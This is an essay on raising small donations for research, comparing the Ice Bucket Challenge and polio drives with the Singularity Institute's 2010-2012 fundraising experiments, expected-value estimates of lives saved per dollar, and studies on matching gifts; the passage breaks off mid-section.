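ALS, also called Lou Gehrig's disease, destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Most people with it die within five years of diagnosis. In the summer of 2014, people began filming themselves tipping a bucket of ice water over their heads, then challenging friends to do the same, give money to an ALS charity, or both. Two men with the disease, Pat Quinn and Pete Frates, led the campaign.

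More than 17 million people posted Ice Bucket Challenge videos. The ALS Association, the largest American charity for the disease, received $115 million in eight weeks (Fortune, 2016). CenterWatch's *Ice Bucket Challenge a boon for ALS research* puts the worldwide total for all ALS groups at about $220 million. That is about $13 per video, so many participants probably didn't donate. The ALS Association credits "millions of people" with the result. If at least two million of them gave to the association, the average gift was under $58.

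The challenge spread because donors recruited other donors without being paid, as a dollar-a-year scheme would need them to. The number of new participants in each round is the number in the previous round, multiplied by how many friends each person names and the share of those friends who take part. If everybody names three people and two of them accept, the number of new participants doubles each round. Starting from one person, 24 doublings give about 17 million, which takes just under seven weeks at one doubling every two days.

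The challenge stopped because of the same arithmetic. After a few weeks, most people who might accept had already done it or seen many videos of it. Once each participant brought in fewer than one new person on average, every round was smaller than the last. Few people would do it again the next summer, because the joke was no longer new.

#### Where the money went

Before the challenge, the association had already chosen four genetics projects to fund, and other donors were waiting to match its contributions once it had the money, according to CenterWatch. It set aside 67% of the $115 million, or about $77 million, for research. Its research spending later exceeded that, reaching more than $89 million according to Public Health Post's *After ALS Went Viral*.

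One grant of $1 million went to Project MinE, an international effort to find genes linked to ALS. In 2016, researchers using money from the challenge identified a gene called NEK1, variations in which account for about 3% of cases. This gave scientists a new target for drugs, though developing a treatment would take much more work.

RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, carried out the main evaluation, using the association's grant records, government funding records and data from the research projects (RTI International's *New Report Quantifies Acceleration of ALS Research Following the Ice Bucket Challenge*). The association's yearly research funding had risen by 187% (ALS Association's *New report shows significant increases in ALS research spending* (2019)). RTI also pointed to growth in federal spending on the disease by the US National Institutes of Health, which spent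 $39 million in 2013 and expected to spend $55 million in 2017.

The challenge almost certainly caused the rise in the association's own grants. The federal increase is much harder to attribute to it, since some of that increase might have happened anyway. RTI is independent, but the association worked with it on the evaluation, so an evaluation by someone with no connection to the charity would be useful.

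The ALS Association estimates that bringing a new drug to market costs over $2 billion on average, about 17 times the $115 million the challenge raised. Companies usually pay for the last and most expensive stage of testing. The association could pay for early research that made an eventual drug more likely, but it needed others to complete the development.

#### After the summer

Philanthropy Roundtable says that repeat gifts brought in tens of millions of dollars more, which is roughly what normal retention rates would predict. If donors had given 24% of the money again the following year, in line with M+R's rate for first-time online donors, the association would have received about $28 million. If 66% of each year's amount had then been given again the next year, all the repeat gifts, including that $28 million, would have totaled about $81 million. People who gave because a friend had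 dared them on Facebook probably gave again at lower rates.

Public Health Post describes the $115 million as twice what the association raised in a typical year, while the association's own account, published by Giving Compass, describes it as many times its annual budget. A return to normal would therefore have meant a fall of at least half. The association had also taken on lasting commitments, including new clinics, and said it would keep spending more than it received until its funding reached a sustainable level. A charity that hires researchers after a windfall has the same problem, because a research programme can easily outlast the public's interest.

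### How the sums compare

| Source of money | Raised at the time | In 2026 dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| March of Dimes radio appeal, January 1938 | $268,000 | $6M |
| March of Dimes drive, 1945 | $18.9M | $340M |
| ALS Association, summer 2014 | $115M | $160M |
| Wikimedia Foundation, year to June 2025 | $187.6M | $195M |
| A dollar each from a hundred million people | $100M | $100M |
| AI safety philanthropy, 2025 | $566M | $580M |

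The right-hand column is adjusted for inflation in American consumer prices. After that adjustment, the 1945 polio drive raised more than half as much as philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, and the Ice Bucket Challenge raised over a quarter as much in one summer.

But none of the three charities got the public to pay for research alone, year after year. The March of Dimes combined research with care for patients, and Wikimedia's donors keep a website running. The ALS Association is the closest precedent for AI safety because it spent most of its windfall on research. However, its income was the shortest-lived of the three.

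### Which conditions AI risk meets

#### Someone to help

Polio and ALS had patients whom donors could see. Roosevelt had polio himself, and by his account most of the envelopes in 1938 came from children who wanted to help other children get well. Existential risk from AI has no patients to show donors, because the harm would come to everyone at some unknown date. If the research works, people will never know they were in danger.

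Donors seem to respond less to the size of a threat than to how visible it is. PBS notes that polio was a smaller public health threat than tuberculosis, heart disease or cancer. Its comparison uses a figure of 100,000 polio cases a year, but the National Archives gives 57,628 for 1952, the year American paralytic cases peaked, so the threat was probably even smaller. Yet Americans gave to fight polio on a scale that few diseases have matched. A fundraiser for AI safety can't assume that people will give in proportion to the number of lives at stake.

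Personal connection can also sustain small gifts over many years. In *Saskatchewan Movement Disorders Program*, a Canadian doctor describes the charity that he and four patients and friends registered in 1972 to support Parkinson's clinics and research. He preferred a dollar from a million people to a million dollars from one person because they could each give again the next year, though he admits nobody was offering him the larger gift. His donors came to identify with the programme and helped it in other ways. AI safety researchers have no clinic where they meet the people they are trying to help.

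#### A cheap way to reach people

AI risk gets attention without paid publicity. *AI 2027* may have reached several times as many people as posted ice bucket videos. But the field lacks a place where the same people return and can be asked again for donations. Wikipedia's readers return every week, and the March of Dimes had volunteers in almost every county. People who read an alarming article about AI usually move on to something else.

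The ALS Association also relied on channels it didn't own: Facebook and participants who were willing to raise money for it. An AI safety charity might have one viral summer in the same way, but it should probably plan as if it won't have another.

#### A habit of giving

The charities made giving part of something people already did. Americans went to a dance for the president's birthday, dropped a coin in a can after lunch, or accepted a dare from a friend, and refusing could be more awkward than taking part. Giving to AI safety has no such custom outside a small community of committed donors, and a person who gives $10 is unlikely to know anyone else who has.

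The number of Americans who give to charity is also falling. Among 219 American nonprofits, the number of active donors in the first half of 2026 was 22% below its 2020 peak, and gifts of $10,000 or more made up 68% of revenue, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Mid-Year 2026 Giving Data* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that gifts from less affluent Americans lagged in 2025. A new tax deduction, available to virtually all taxpayers from 2026, should bring in more small donors, but it would help every charity, so AI safety would still have to compete for them.

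#### A goal people can picture

A polio vaccine was easy to imagine, and everyone could tell when it arrived in April 1955. Wikipedia's goal is even simpler, and anyone can check whether the site loads. AI safety research has no obvious equivalent of the vaccine's arrival. Researchers disagree about what would count as solving alignment, and a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Advocates' goals are easier to picture, such as passing a law or getting a company to stop a training run.

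#### A need for the money

AI safety could put new money to use more easily than the early polio campaign could. Weaver had to coax medical schools into accepting large grants, whereas AI safety already has research groups, training programmes and experienced grantmakers. In this respect it looks more like the ALS Association, which had four projects ready to start.

The large donors who built that capacity also make it harder to appeal to the public. Critics objected when Wikipedia's foundation asked for donations while holding $328 million in reserves. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than three times that sum to AI safety in 2026 alone. A charity asking for small donations would have to explain why it needs them when a billionaire already funds the field. It might, for instance, want to be independent of him or do work that his foundation won't fund.

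## The Singularity Institute's search for one-dollar donors, 2010 to 2012

The Singularity Institute had a stronger case for needing small donations than AI safety groups have today, because nobody was yet giving the field hundreds of millions of dollars. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year when the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed it in February 2011. Four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000 each. About half a million people giving a dollar each could have covered a year's expenses.

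American tax law made small gifts worth more to the institute than their face value. To remain a public charity, an organisation normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, measured over several years, and gifts from any one person count only up to 2% of the total. The support that doesn't count can therefore be at most twice the support that does, so each extra dollar from a small donor lets the charity accept about two more from a large donor such as Peter Thiel. Some charities can keep their status with as little as 10% public support, and each small donor's dollar lets them accept about nine more. The institute told its supporters that it was running short of gifts that counted as public support.

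### A banner on Craigslist

The most ambitious idea was the "Craigslist Revolution", a plan to raise about $1 billion for charity without asking the public for money. A reader of LessWrong, a discussion site the institute had founded in 2009, proposed it in 2010.

Jim Buckmaster, the chief executive of the classified advertising website Craigslist, had said in 2006 that the company would consider raising money for charity if enough users asked for it. Its founder, Craig Newmark, had more recently told the LessWrong reader by email that they were still open to the idea. The plan was to put a line of text advertising at the top of Craigslist's pages, with a large X that would let users close it permanently. Craigslist would give away the money it earned from the advertising.

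The proposer assumed 20 billion page views a month and advertising income of about $200 million a year. That is roughly 83 cents per thousand views, well below the $3.64 that charities paid for display advertisements in 2025, so the estimate does not look inflated. His very low estimate was $100 million over the five years.

The proposer defended the plan with Yudkowsky's thought experiment about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. If tiny harms add up like other quantities, enough specks must outweigh the torture, a conclusion many people reject. The proposer argued that people could support his plan without settling the question, because Craigslist had only millions of users, and their combined annoyance would be trivial beside the suffering that a billion dollars could relieve.

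Over five years, users would see 1.2 trillion pages, so each page view would raise about a twelfth of a cent. The plan would do more good than harm if the banner harmed users less, per page view, than a good charity could help people with a twelfth of a cent. That seems likely if the only harm is annoyance. But in 2019, after testing a banner on his own website, one reader returned to the discussion and disputed that it was harmless. His results, like those of experiments at Pandora and Mozilla, suggested that advertising does lasting harm to a site. He thought a banner on Craigslist could prevent a great many sales and rentals, and those losses would be much larger than dust specks for the people who bore them.

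#### Would Craigslist agree?

The proposer wanted to collect 50,000 supporters on a Facebook page, and he was sure that many would persuade the company. Each person who joined would then have "created" $20,000 for charity. He thought $20,000 of advertising, or 40 cents per supporter, might recruit all 50,000 within a week, and he offered to match the first $250.

Other readers doubted that 50,000 people would impress a company with millions of users, especially since a Facebook page counts only the people who agree. One suggested asking Craigslist what evidence would convince it. Another had proposed almost the same idea to Newmark and Buckmaster in 2007, and they had refused. A third compared the money to a billion-dollar bill that had been lying in the road for four years. Before trying to pick it up, he wanted to know why no popular cause had already done so.

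#### Who would get the money?

The proposer left this for later, which bothered many readers. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach, a health charity that several of them admired, could use about $2.5 million more in 2010. The banner would bring in that much in under five days. Supporters replied that a charity with a steady income could hire staff and start new projects, or that an investment fund could hold the money and pay out the interest. One reader warned that charities would waste money competing for the money, since a charity with a 12% chance of winning a billion dollars could rationally spend $100 million on marketing.

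AI risk would probably have received little funding. Readers expected the general public to prefer familiar causes, and one doubted that a lack of money was holding back AI research. Another suggested naming a few appealing charities on the Facebook page and giving the rest of the money to less appealing but more effective ones. This might have worked, but users who joined to help sick children could reasonably have felt misled.

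Craigslist never ran the banner.

### A dollar a day on Philanthroper

In 2011 the institute asked the public directly for $1 donations on Philanthroper. The website, launched early that year, presented one small charity a day and let each visitor give it exactly $1. Your Commonwealth's *Philanthroper* (2011) quotes the founder, journalist Mark Wilson, as saying that nobody could get the average Twitter user to give $25 on a whim. He hoped that people would give a dollar as readily as they bought a phone app, and make a habit of it. He looked for charities with annual revenue of $1 million or less, which included the institute.

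Wilson promoted the appeal himself in *Give $1 to Stop Terminators. Seriously*, published on the popular technology site Gizmodo. He joked about the killer robots in the Terminator films, then explained that the institute's researchers were trying to work out how to make AI "altruistic" rather than indifferent or hostile to people. He admitted the task might be impossible.

Philanthroper processed donations through mPayy, a specialist payment company that took one cent of each dollar. PayPal and similar services would have taken 30 cents or more, according to The Next Web's *Philanthroper is the Groupon of crowdsourced social giving* (2011). Philanthroper itself took nothing and hoped to earn its revenue from advertising.

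The low fee came with some inconvenience. Donors had to sign up with mPayy as well as Philanthroper, and some could not verify their bank accounts until the next day. Philanthroper accepted money only from American bank accounts (Springwise, *Site profiles a different charity every day for micro-donations*, 2011), which excluded the institute's supporters abroad. They could still give through PayPal on the institute's own website, where they could also give more than a dollar.

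Losing even a modest share of donors at the sign-up stage would have cancelled the saving. The institute would have received at most 70 cents from a dollar paid through PayPal, against 99 cents through mPayy, so mPayy was the better choice only if it put off fewer than about 29% of the people who would have paid through PayPal. The match lowered that limit to about 15%, because a group of existing supporters had promised to add a dollar for every dollar given that day, making a completed gift worth $1.99 through mPayy and about $1.70 through PayPal.

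Neither the institute nor Philanthroper seems to have published how much the appeal raised. Philanthroper's launch day brought in about $200, according to Your Commonwealth. If the institute's appeal raised ten times as much, the institute received about $4,000 including the match, enough for three days of its spending. Philanthroper reopened the appeal over the following weekend, which would have helped people still waiting for their bank accounts to clear.

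### A credit card for the institute

The institute also had an affinity card, a Capital One Visa whose cash rewards went to the institute instead of the cardholder. If the rewards came to 1% of purchases, someone who spent $10,000 a year on the card would raise $100. A thousand such people would raise $100,000 a year, as much as 100,000 one-dollar donors would give before fees.

Some LessWrong readers thought the card was a painless way to give. Others pointed out that they could get the same rewards in cash from another card and donate them. One already did this, and also gave away the further 1% he earned on the donation. The affinity card's advantage was that people would not have to remember to donate their rewards. But a critic replied that a monthly bank transfer would work just as well and took only one form to set up. Anyone who used the affinity card to avoid that form would lose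 money if another card paid better rewards.

The card was for residents of the fifty states, and Capital One could reject applicants, as it did one reader who was 18 and earned less than $5,000 a year. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) announced that the institute planned to advertise the card to diversify its funding, and MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) repeated the plan that December.

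### Larger gifts from a smaller crowd

Alongside these experiments, the institute ran fundraising drives about twice a year, usually with a match.

| Drive | Goal, before any match | Match | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Challenge, to February 2010 | $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | $88,160 on the last day |
| Tallinn-Evans Challenge, to January 2011 | $125,000 | $125,000 | Met |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | $125,000 | Met two days early |
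| Winter 2011–12 | $100,000 | None advertised | About 20% in late December |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | Dollar for dollar | $70,000 in the last month |

The first figure comes from Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* (2010). A science blogger shared the appeal there because he thought about a third of his readers were sympathetic to transhumanism, the idea of using technology to go beyond human limits. The summer 2012 figure is from *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). For the following winter, the institute had $115,000 in matching funds, according to *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012).

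The two successful drives of 2011 raised a total of $500,000 including the matches, about as much as the institute spent in a year. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) credits the first match to Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans. When the institute thanked its donors, it correctly wrote that it depended entirely on individuals, though these included Thiel.

Most gifts that supporters mentioned publicly were far larger than a dollar. In the discussion of the summer 2011 drive, one reader reported giving $5,100, the whole balance of a bank account. Others gave $2,000, about $1,047 and $500, and a student gave £300, a tenth of their summer internship pay. People who gave $10 may have been less inclined to mention it. Still, if the average gift was $500, the institute needed only 250 donors to raise its $125,000.

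A commenter on *2011 summer matching challenge success* (2011) recalled that the total had been under $30,000 about two weeks earlier. If that is right, supporters gave at least $95,000 in the last two weeks. The commenter wondered whether Yudkowsky's announcement about new chapters of his Harry Potter fan fiction had helped. This is plausible because the stories reached many people who had no other connection with the institute, but the approaching deadline could also explain the rush.

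The winter drive was to pay for a new website, research papers and a bigger Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. In late December Louie (2011), who worked for the institute, posted *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* on LessWrong. The drive was in a better position than the title suggests, because it had more than three weeks left and the summer drive had been at about the same stage two weeks before its deadline. However, the winter drive had no matching donations to encourage a rush at the end, and it is unclear whether it reached its goal.

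Readers thought the appeal itself was part of the problem. One noted that the first plan on the institute's list was to hold the Summit, which already broke even, so an extra donation would make no difference to it. He drafted a new appeal explaining what the researchers were working on and why. Another reader was put off because a representative had told GiveWell that the institute had no immediate plans for more money. Louie dismissed that account as unrepresentative.

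### What the tax filings showed

Earlier in 2011, a LessWrong reader who was deciding whether to donate had reviewed the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI* (2011). The title abbreviates the institute's full name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Thiel and several other large donors had supplied most of the income, though the reader had expected to find many small gifts from people interested in the future.

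Donations had grown noticeably from 2006, when new large donors arrived. In 2007, Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. The institute still depended heavily on Thiel three years later. In February 2011, it told GiveWell that it had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from him, or between 36% and 50% of the total.

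The institute had less than a year's spending in reserve if he stopped giving. It had also reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly as much as supporters gave in the summer 2011 drive, and was trying to recover the money in court. By 2011, board members were checking the bank accounts themselves. Three of the five members were major recent donors, according to a comment on *SIAI*, so large donors, who supplied most of the money, now also had a majority on the board.

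The evidence that the donor base was widening is weaker. People at the institute told the reader that 2010 looked like its best year yet for the amount given and the number of donors, but the tax filing for that year was not yet out. The reader's list of donors also left out gifts under $5,000, so it could not show whether the number of small donors was growing.

The matching drives offer some independent support. Two people financed the match that ended in January 2011, while the institute named 19 backers for that summer's $125,000 match, counting a married couple as one. Split evenly, that would have been about $6,600 each. The institute was finding more people who could give hundreds or thousands of dollars, which made it somewhat less dependent on Thiel, but there is no sign that it had found many one-dollar donors.

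## What donors are told their money will do

Supporters who gave the Singularity Institute $500 or $5,000 had been told that few other uses of the money would do as much good. The institute's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the greatest expected benefit to humanity per dollar. The following summer, the Singularity Institute (2011) told donors that a matched gift would "double your impact" and quoted Peter Thiel calling its work "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

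### Eight lives for a dollar

The best-known number behind these appeals came from Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute. She gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit on the value of back-of-the-envelope calculations. A LessWrong post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, lists the four probabilities she used. Each is the probability of a step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

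| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People build advanced AI before humanity dies out in some other way | 80% | 80% |
| Without safeguards, the AI kills everyone | 80% | 64% |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% | 26% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% | 7.7% |

The post rounds the result to 7%. Salamon applied it to the roughly 7 billion people then alive, and 7.7% of 7 billion is about 538 million expected lives.

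A sceptical reporter in the audience, writing for The New Atlantis (2009), guessed that the 7% was the chance of the world ending. On Salamon's inputs, the 7% is the chance that current work prevents that outcome, and the chance of the world ending is 64% if nobody builds safeguards.

She then estimated "something like 800 lives" per $100 of funding, according to a transcript that a reader quoted in the discussion of the 2011 appeal. She gave the same figure for half a day of work. Neither account of the talk includes the total cost she used, but it must have been close to $67 million, which is 538 million lives divided by eight lives per dollar. Dividing the same number of lives by 800 per half-day gives about 670,000 half-days, or 1,300 working years. The two totals agree if a year's work costs about $50,000, which is close to what the institute paid its staff.

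Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but she also said that the bargain seemed robust and that a slower transition to advanced AI might make the figure only about ten times smaller. A critic later summarized her claim as eight lives per dollar donated to the institute, which was not quite what she had said. Her defenders replied that she was estimating the value of work on AI risk in general. But according to The New Atlantis, she ended by asking people to fund the institute, so a listener could easily have applied the estimate to it. Salamon later wrote that her estimate was lower but still high, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

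The estimate is persuasive because it stays high even under pessimistic assumptions. Halving all four probabilities reduces it to one-sixteenth, or half a life per dollar. GiveWell had estimated in 2009 that the health charity VillageReach would save lives for under $1,000 each, so even the reduced figure looks 500 times better. One reader of the 2011 appeal wrote that if the claim was true, he would give his money to the institute. Another thought that a rough calculation with such a high result was probably wrong.

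The estimated cost of saving a life through ordinary charities had already risen under closer inspection. In 2009 many people repeated a figure of $200, and by 2011 some estimates had reached $1,600. Researchers could at least check those estimates against deaths from malaria or worm infections, but they have no way to count extinctions prevented by the institute.

Eight lives per dollar is also an average over the whole $67 million, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. At its 2011 rate of spending, the institute would have needed more than 130 years to spend $67 million. The figure is impossible at today's level of funding, because at eight lives per dollar, the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects philanthropists to give in 2026 would save 14.8 billion people, far more than are alive.

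#### Two other attempts

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* assumes that a hundred good papers on AI safety, at $100,000 each, would convince the 30% of AI researchers who did not yet take the subject seriously but could be persuaded. If AI posed a 10% risk of extinction, the papers would lower it by three percentage points for $10 million. The post puts the result at a little over two lives saved per dollar, a figure so large that the author immediately distrusted the model. Its inputs actually give 21 lives per dollar, ten times as many.

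The LessWrong post that recorded Salamon's inputs also raises the possibility that the work could do harm. It gives a 20% chance that intelligence would turn out to be "clean", meaning that researchers could describe it with precise theory, and a 60% chance that it would be "messy". The institute was preparing for the clean case. If it also discouraged research on messy systems, it could make people less safe in the more likely, messy case. Salamon's four probabilities don't account for donations that make things worse.

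### Discounting a guess

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should not take estimates like these at face value, even if they were as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose a donor can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but also has a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. A donor who simply compares the estimates has to let the child drown and fund the research instead. Karnofsky also argued that if donors took estimates literally, charities would learn to advertise the highest number they could defend and keep quiet about the details.

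His remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what you would have believed about a typical gift before you saw the estimate. A beer-rating website does something similar by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. If a restaurant guide did this, a new restaurant with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, while an old favourite with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

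Charities don't have review counts, so Karnofsky used the spread of the possible errors instead. Let the prior have mean P and standard deviation s, and let the new estimate be X, with an error whose standard deviation is e. If both follow a bell curve, then:

**Adjusted estimate = (P/s² + X/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)**

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request. Suppose a donor's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted estimate is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted estimate is about 0.1, so the donor has learned almost nothing.

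When the error is as large as the claim, the formula becomes X/(X² + 1), so a bigger claim deserves less weight than a modest one. Karnofsky used this to address "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless you pay five dollars. A large enough number of victims seems to justify paying, however unlikely the threat, but under this formula, naming more victims weakens the case for paying.

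#### How much the discount removes

The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Charities' cost-effectiveness probably differs by multiples more than by fixed amounts, and GiveWell notes that the same method works on logarithms. Suppose a good charity typically saves a life for $1,000, give or take a factor of ten, and Salamon's figure of 12.5 cents could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The median adjusted estimate is then about $400 per life. If her figure could be wrong by only a factor of ten, the median is $11. A donor who accepts Karnofsky's method can still find AI safety an excellent buy if he trusts the estimate enough.

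Some LessWrong readers rejected the prior. One reader could imagine many worlds in which a little money has an enormous effect, and did not think them especially unlikely. Another thought that even unlimited funding would reduce the total risk by only about 1%. That reduction would save 70 million lives in expectation, so the estimate of eight lives saved per dollar could hold for the first $9 million at most.

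Karnofsky had argued about this with the philosopher Nick Beckstead in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Beckstead compared giving to voting, which nobody calls a mugging even though a voter in some swing states has only about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. He believed that a lifetime of effective donations could lower existential risk by one in a billion. Salamon's figure implies about the same reduction from a single dollar. Beckstead was defending a minimum rather than giving his best guess, but the gap still shows how widely estimates could differ between two sympathetic people.

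Karnofsky replied that he would happily pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers, but he had no idea how likely the institute was to succeed. Beckstead thought a person could be confident that the probability was above some lower limit, such as one in a million, without knowing it exactly. Karnofsky would not set any lower limit on the institute's chance of success.

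The institute did not defend the argument from tiny probabilities. When Karnofsky raised it in a February 2011 interview, the institute's representatives told GiveWell, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." That is consistent with Salamon's talk, since 7% is not a tiny probability. But the institute then had to show that its own work justified a figure anywhere near 7%.

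### Could the institute use more money?

An estimate of lives saved per dollar is of little use to a donor if the charity has no good use for more money. When GiveWell asked whether more funding would lead to more work, the institute said its president, Michael Vassar, wanted to assemble a panel of experts on confusing subjects such as nutrition, though perhaps at a separate organisation. It was also considering better living and working space. A project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but the institute did not yet have the team or the theoretical groundwork for it.

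Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's controversial premises but doubted that its people could act on them. He wanted to see patents, respected publications or commercial products as evidence. The institute was trying to publish more, but worried that sharing general advances in AI would help others build a dangerous system first. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote in the comments on GiveWell's blog that the institute's representatives had since implied they could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how they would use it.

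Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) expanded his criticism. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, thought the objections were generally either correct, especially about how badly the organisation had been run, or mistaken but never clearly answered in writing. The institute had since acquired a donor database and a strategic plan. Yudkowsky credited the improvements to more generous funding, but Muehlhauser replied that many of them had cost very little. Yudkowsky then explained that the money had kept the institute going until it found somebody who could run it, which is a real use for a donation but hard to describe in an appeal.

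Muehlhauser also published a list of projects that the institute could start almost immediately if it had the money. The list was a better answer to the question about room for more funding than any estimate of lives saved, because donors could judge whether each project was worth the price. One reader wanted him to also write a detailed six-month plan and hold donations in escrow, returning them if the institute did not raise enough to carry it out. Muehlhauser liked the idea but thought it would take 40 to 100 hours of work.

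Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this and led Open Philanthropy as it became the field's largest funder. By then he could pay specialists to spend weeks investigating a grant, which a person giving $50 cannot do.

### When a matching gift adds money

Promising to match donations is simpler than estimating lives saved. A large donor offers to add a set sum for every dollar others give, up to a limit. Whether this doubles the impact of those other donors depends on what the large donor would otherwise have done with the money.

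SFF, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, offers some of its support as matching pledges, which a charity receives only to the extent that outside donations match them. MIRI told donors in its drive at the end of 2025 that its SFF matching grant worked this way. Unmatched money stays with SFF's funders, who can give it to another group or to the same group later.

So a donor to a matched drive does move real money, but mostly from one AI safety group to another. Let m be the amount added per dollar, and let a be the good that the added money would have done elsewhere, as a fraction of the good it does here. The value of giving a dollar is then:

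**1 + m × (1 − a)**

If a funder matches donations one for one and would otherwise have given the matching money to something 80% as good, a donor's dollar does $1.20 worth of good. It does $2 worth only if the funder would otherwise have wasted the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives mostly to AI work, so the other charities it would fund are probably quite close substitutes. A donor who thinks the matched charity is far better than the others SFF supports has more reason to care about the match.

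The formula also assumes that the drive will end below its limit. The institute's summer 2011 drive used up its whole match two days before the deadline, so if one person had held back $500, later donors would probably have claimed the same matching money. In the drive that ended in February 2010, donors were still $11,840 short of the limit on the last day. An extra dollar then probably did release another, if the backers kept strictly to their terms. They may not have, since someone who cares enough about a charity to offer it $100,000 has little reason to withhold the last few thousand.

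### Whether matches make people give more

Even an illusory match could help a charity if it persuades people to donate. Dean Karlan and John List tested whether match offers do this in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), using letters to 50,083 previous donors to a liberal American nonprofit. A random 16,687 received an ordinary appeal. The other 33,396 received the same letter with an offer to match their gifts at one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. The letters also varied in match limit and suggested gift size.

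| | No match | Any match |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Given per letter, before the match | $0.81 | $0.97 |

The match raised the share of people who gave by 22% and the money raised per letter by 19%, while the average gift hardly changed. Offering two or three dollars instead of one made no clear difference, so a large donor who offers a triple match may gain nothing from the extra money. Across the 33,396 matched letters, the increase came to about $5,000, and most of the people who gave would have given anyway.

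Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Small Matches and Charitable Giving* (2011), Karlan, List and Eldar Shafir studied nearly 20,000 previous donors to another charity and found only weak evidence that matches worked. Active supporters tended to respond well, but people who had stopped giving either ignored the match or gave less. In *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?* (2007), Stephan Meier studied students at the University of Zurich. More of them gave while a match was on offer, but fewer gave once it ended, and the net effect on participation was negative.

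A charity may do better by using the large gift differently. In *Matched Fundraising* (2011), Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul report an experiment with the Bavarian State Opera, which was raising money for children's music projects. Letters told some opera-goers that a donor had already given €60,000, and others that the donor would match their gifts. About the same share of people responded to each letter, but the size of their gifts differed.

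| What the letter said about the large donor | Average gift, before any match |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €74 |
| Has already given €60,000 | €132 |
| Will add 50 cents per euro | €101 |
| Will add one euro per euro | €92 |

People seem to have taken the large gift as a sign that the project was good. When the donor offered to match their gifts, some let the match replace part of what they would have given. Daniel Rondeau and John List had found something similar in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (2008), where announcing an unconditional gift raised contributions in a field experiment but offering a match did not.

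For AI safety, these results suggest announcing Tallinn's support and leaving out the match. But LessWrong readers may not respond as opera-goers in Munich did, and many of them will ask what happens to the unmatched money. SFF may also want the match because a charity's ability to attract outside donors shows its funders that other people value its work. That information is useful even if the match doesn't raise any extra money.

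### Fear, sympathy and the end of the world

An appeal about AI risk can also tell readers that they may be among the victims, but this is a very weak financial argument for donating. On Salamon's optimistic estimate of eight lives saved per dollar, each dollar would cut a person's chance of being killed by about 1.1 in a billion. That reduction is worth about one cent to someone who values her own life at $10 million, or about six cents if she values the lives of four relatives equally. Nearly all the benefit goes to strangers, so a selfish reader would be better off not donating.

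Fear can still move people who don't do this arithmetic. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) and found that frightening messages had a moderate effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. A health campaign can tell smokers to quit, but giving $10 to a research group is a much less convincing way to prevent the end of the world. Most of the studies were also not about donations.

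#### One child and many

Charities also commonly appeal to sympathy for a particular person. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger affecting millions. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift to $1.43.

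This finding has not held up well. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016), a review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley, found only a small average effect across many studies, and a larger repetition of the Rokia experiment by Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) did not find the effect. If the effect is real, Salamon's 800 lives may be a worse appeal than one life. AI safety groups have no individual victim to show donors, but they may have lost less by this than fundraisers used to think.

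#### How bad is extinction?

Many people who work on existential risk believe that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because it would also prevent all future lives. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether the public agrees in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States.

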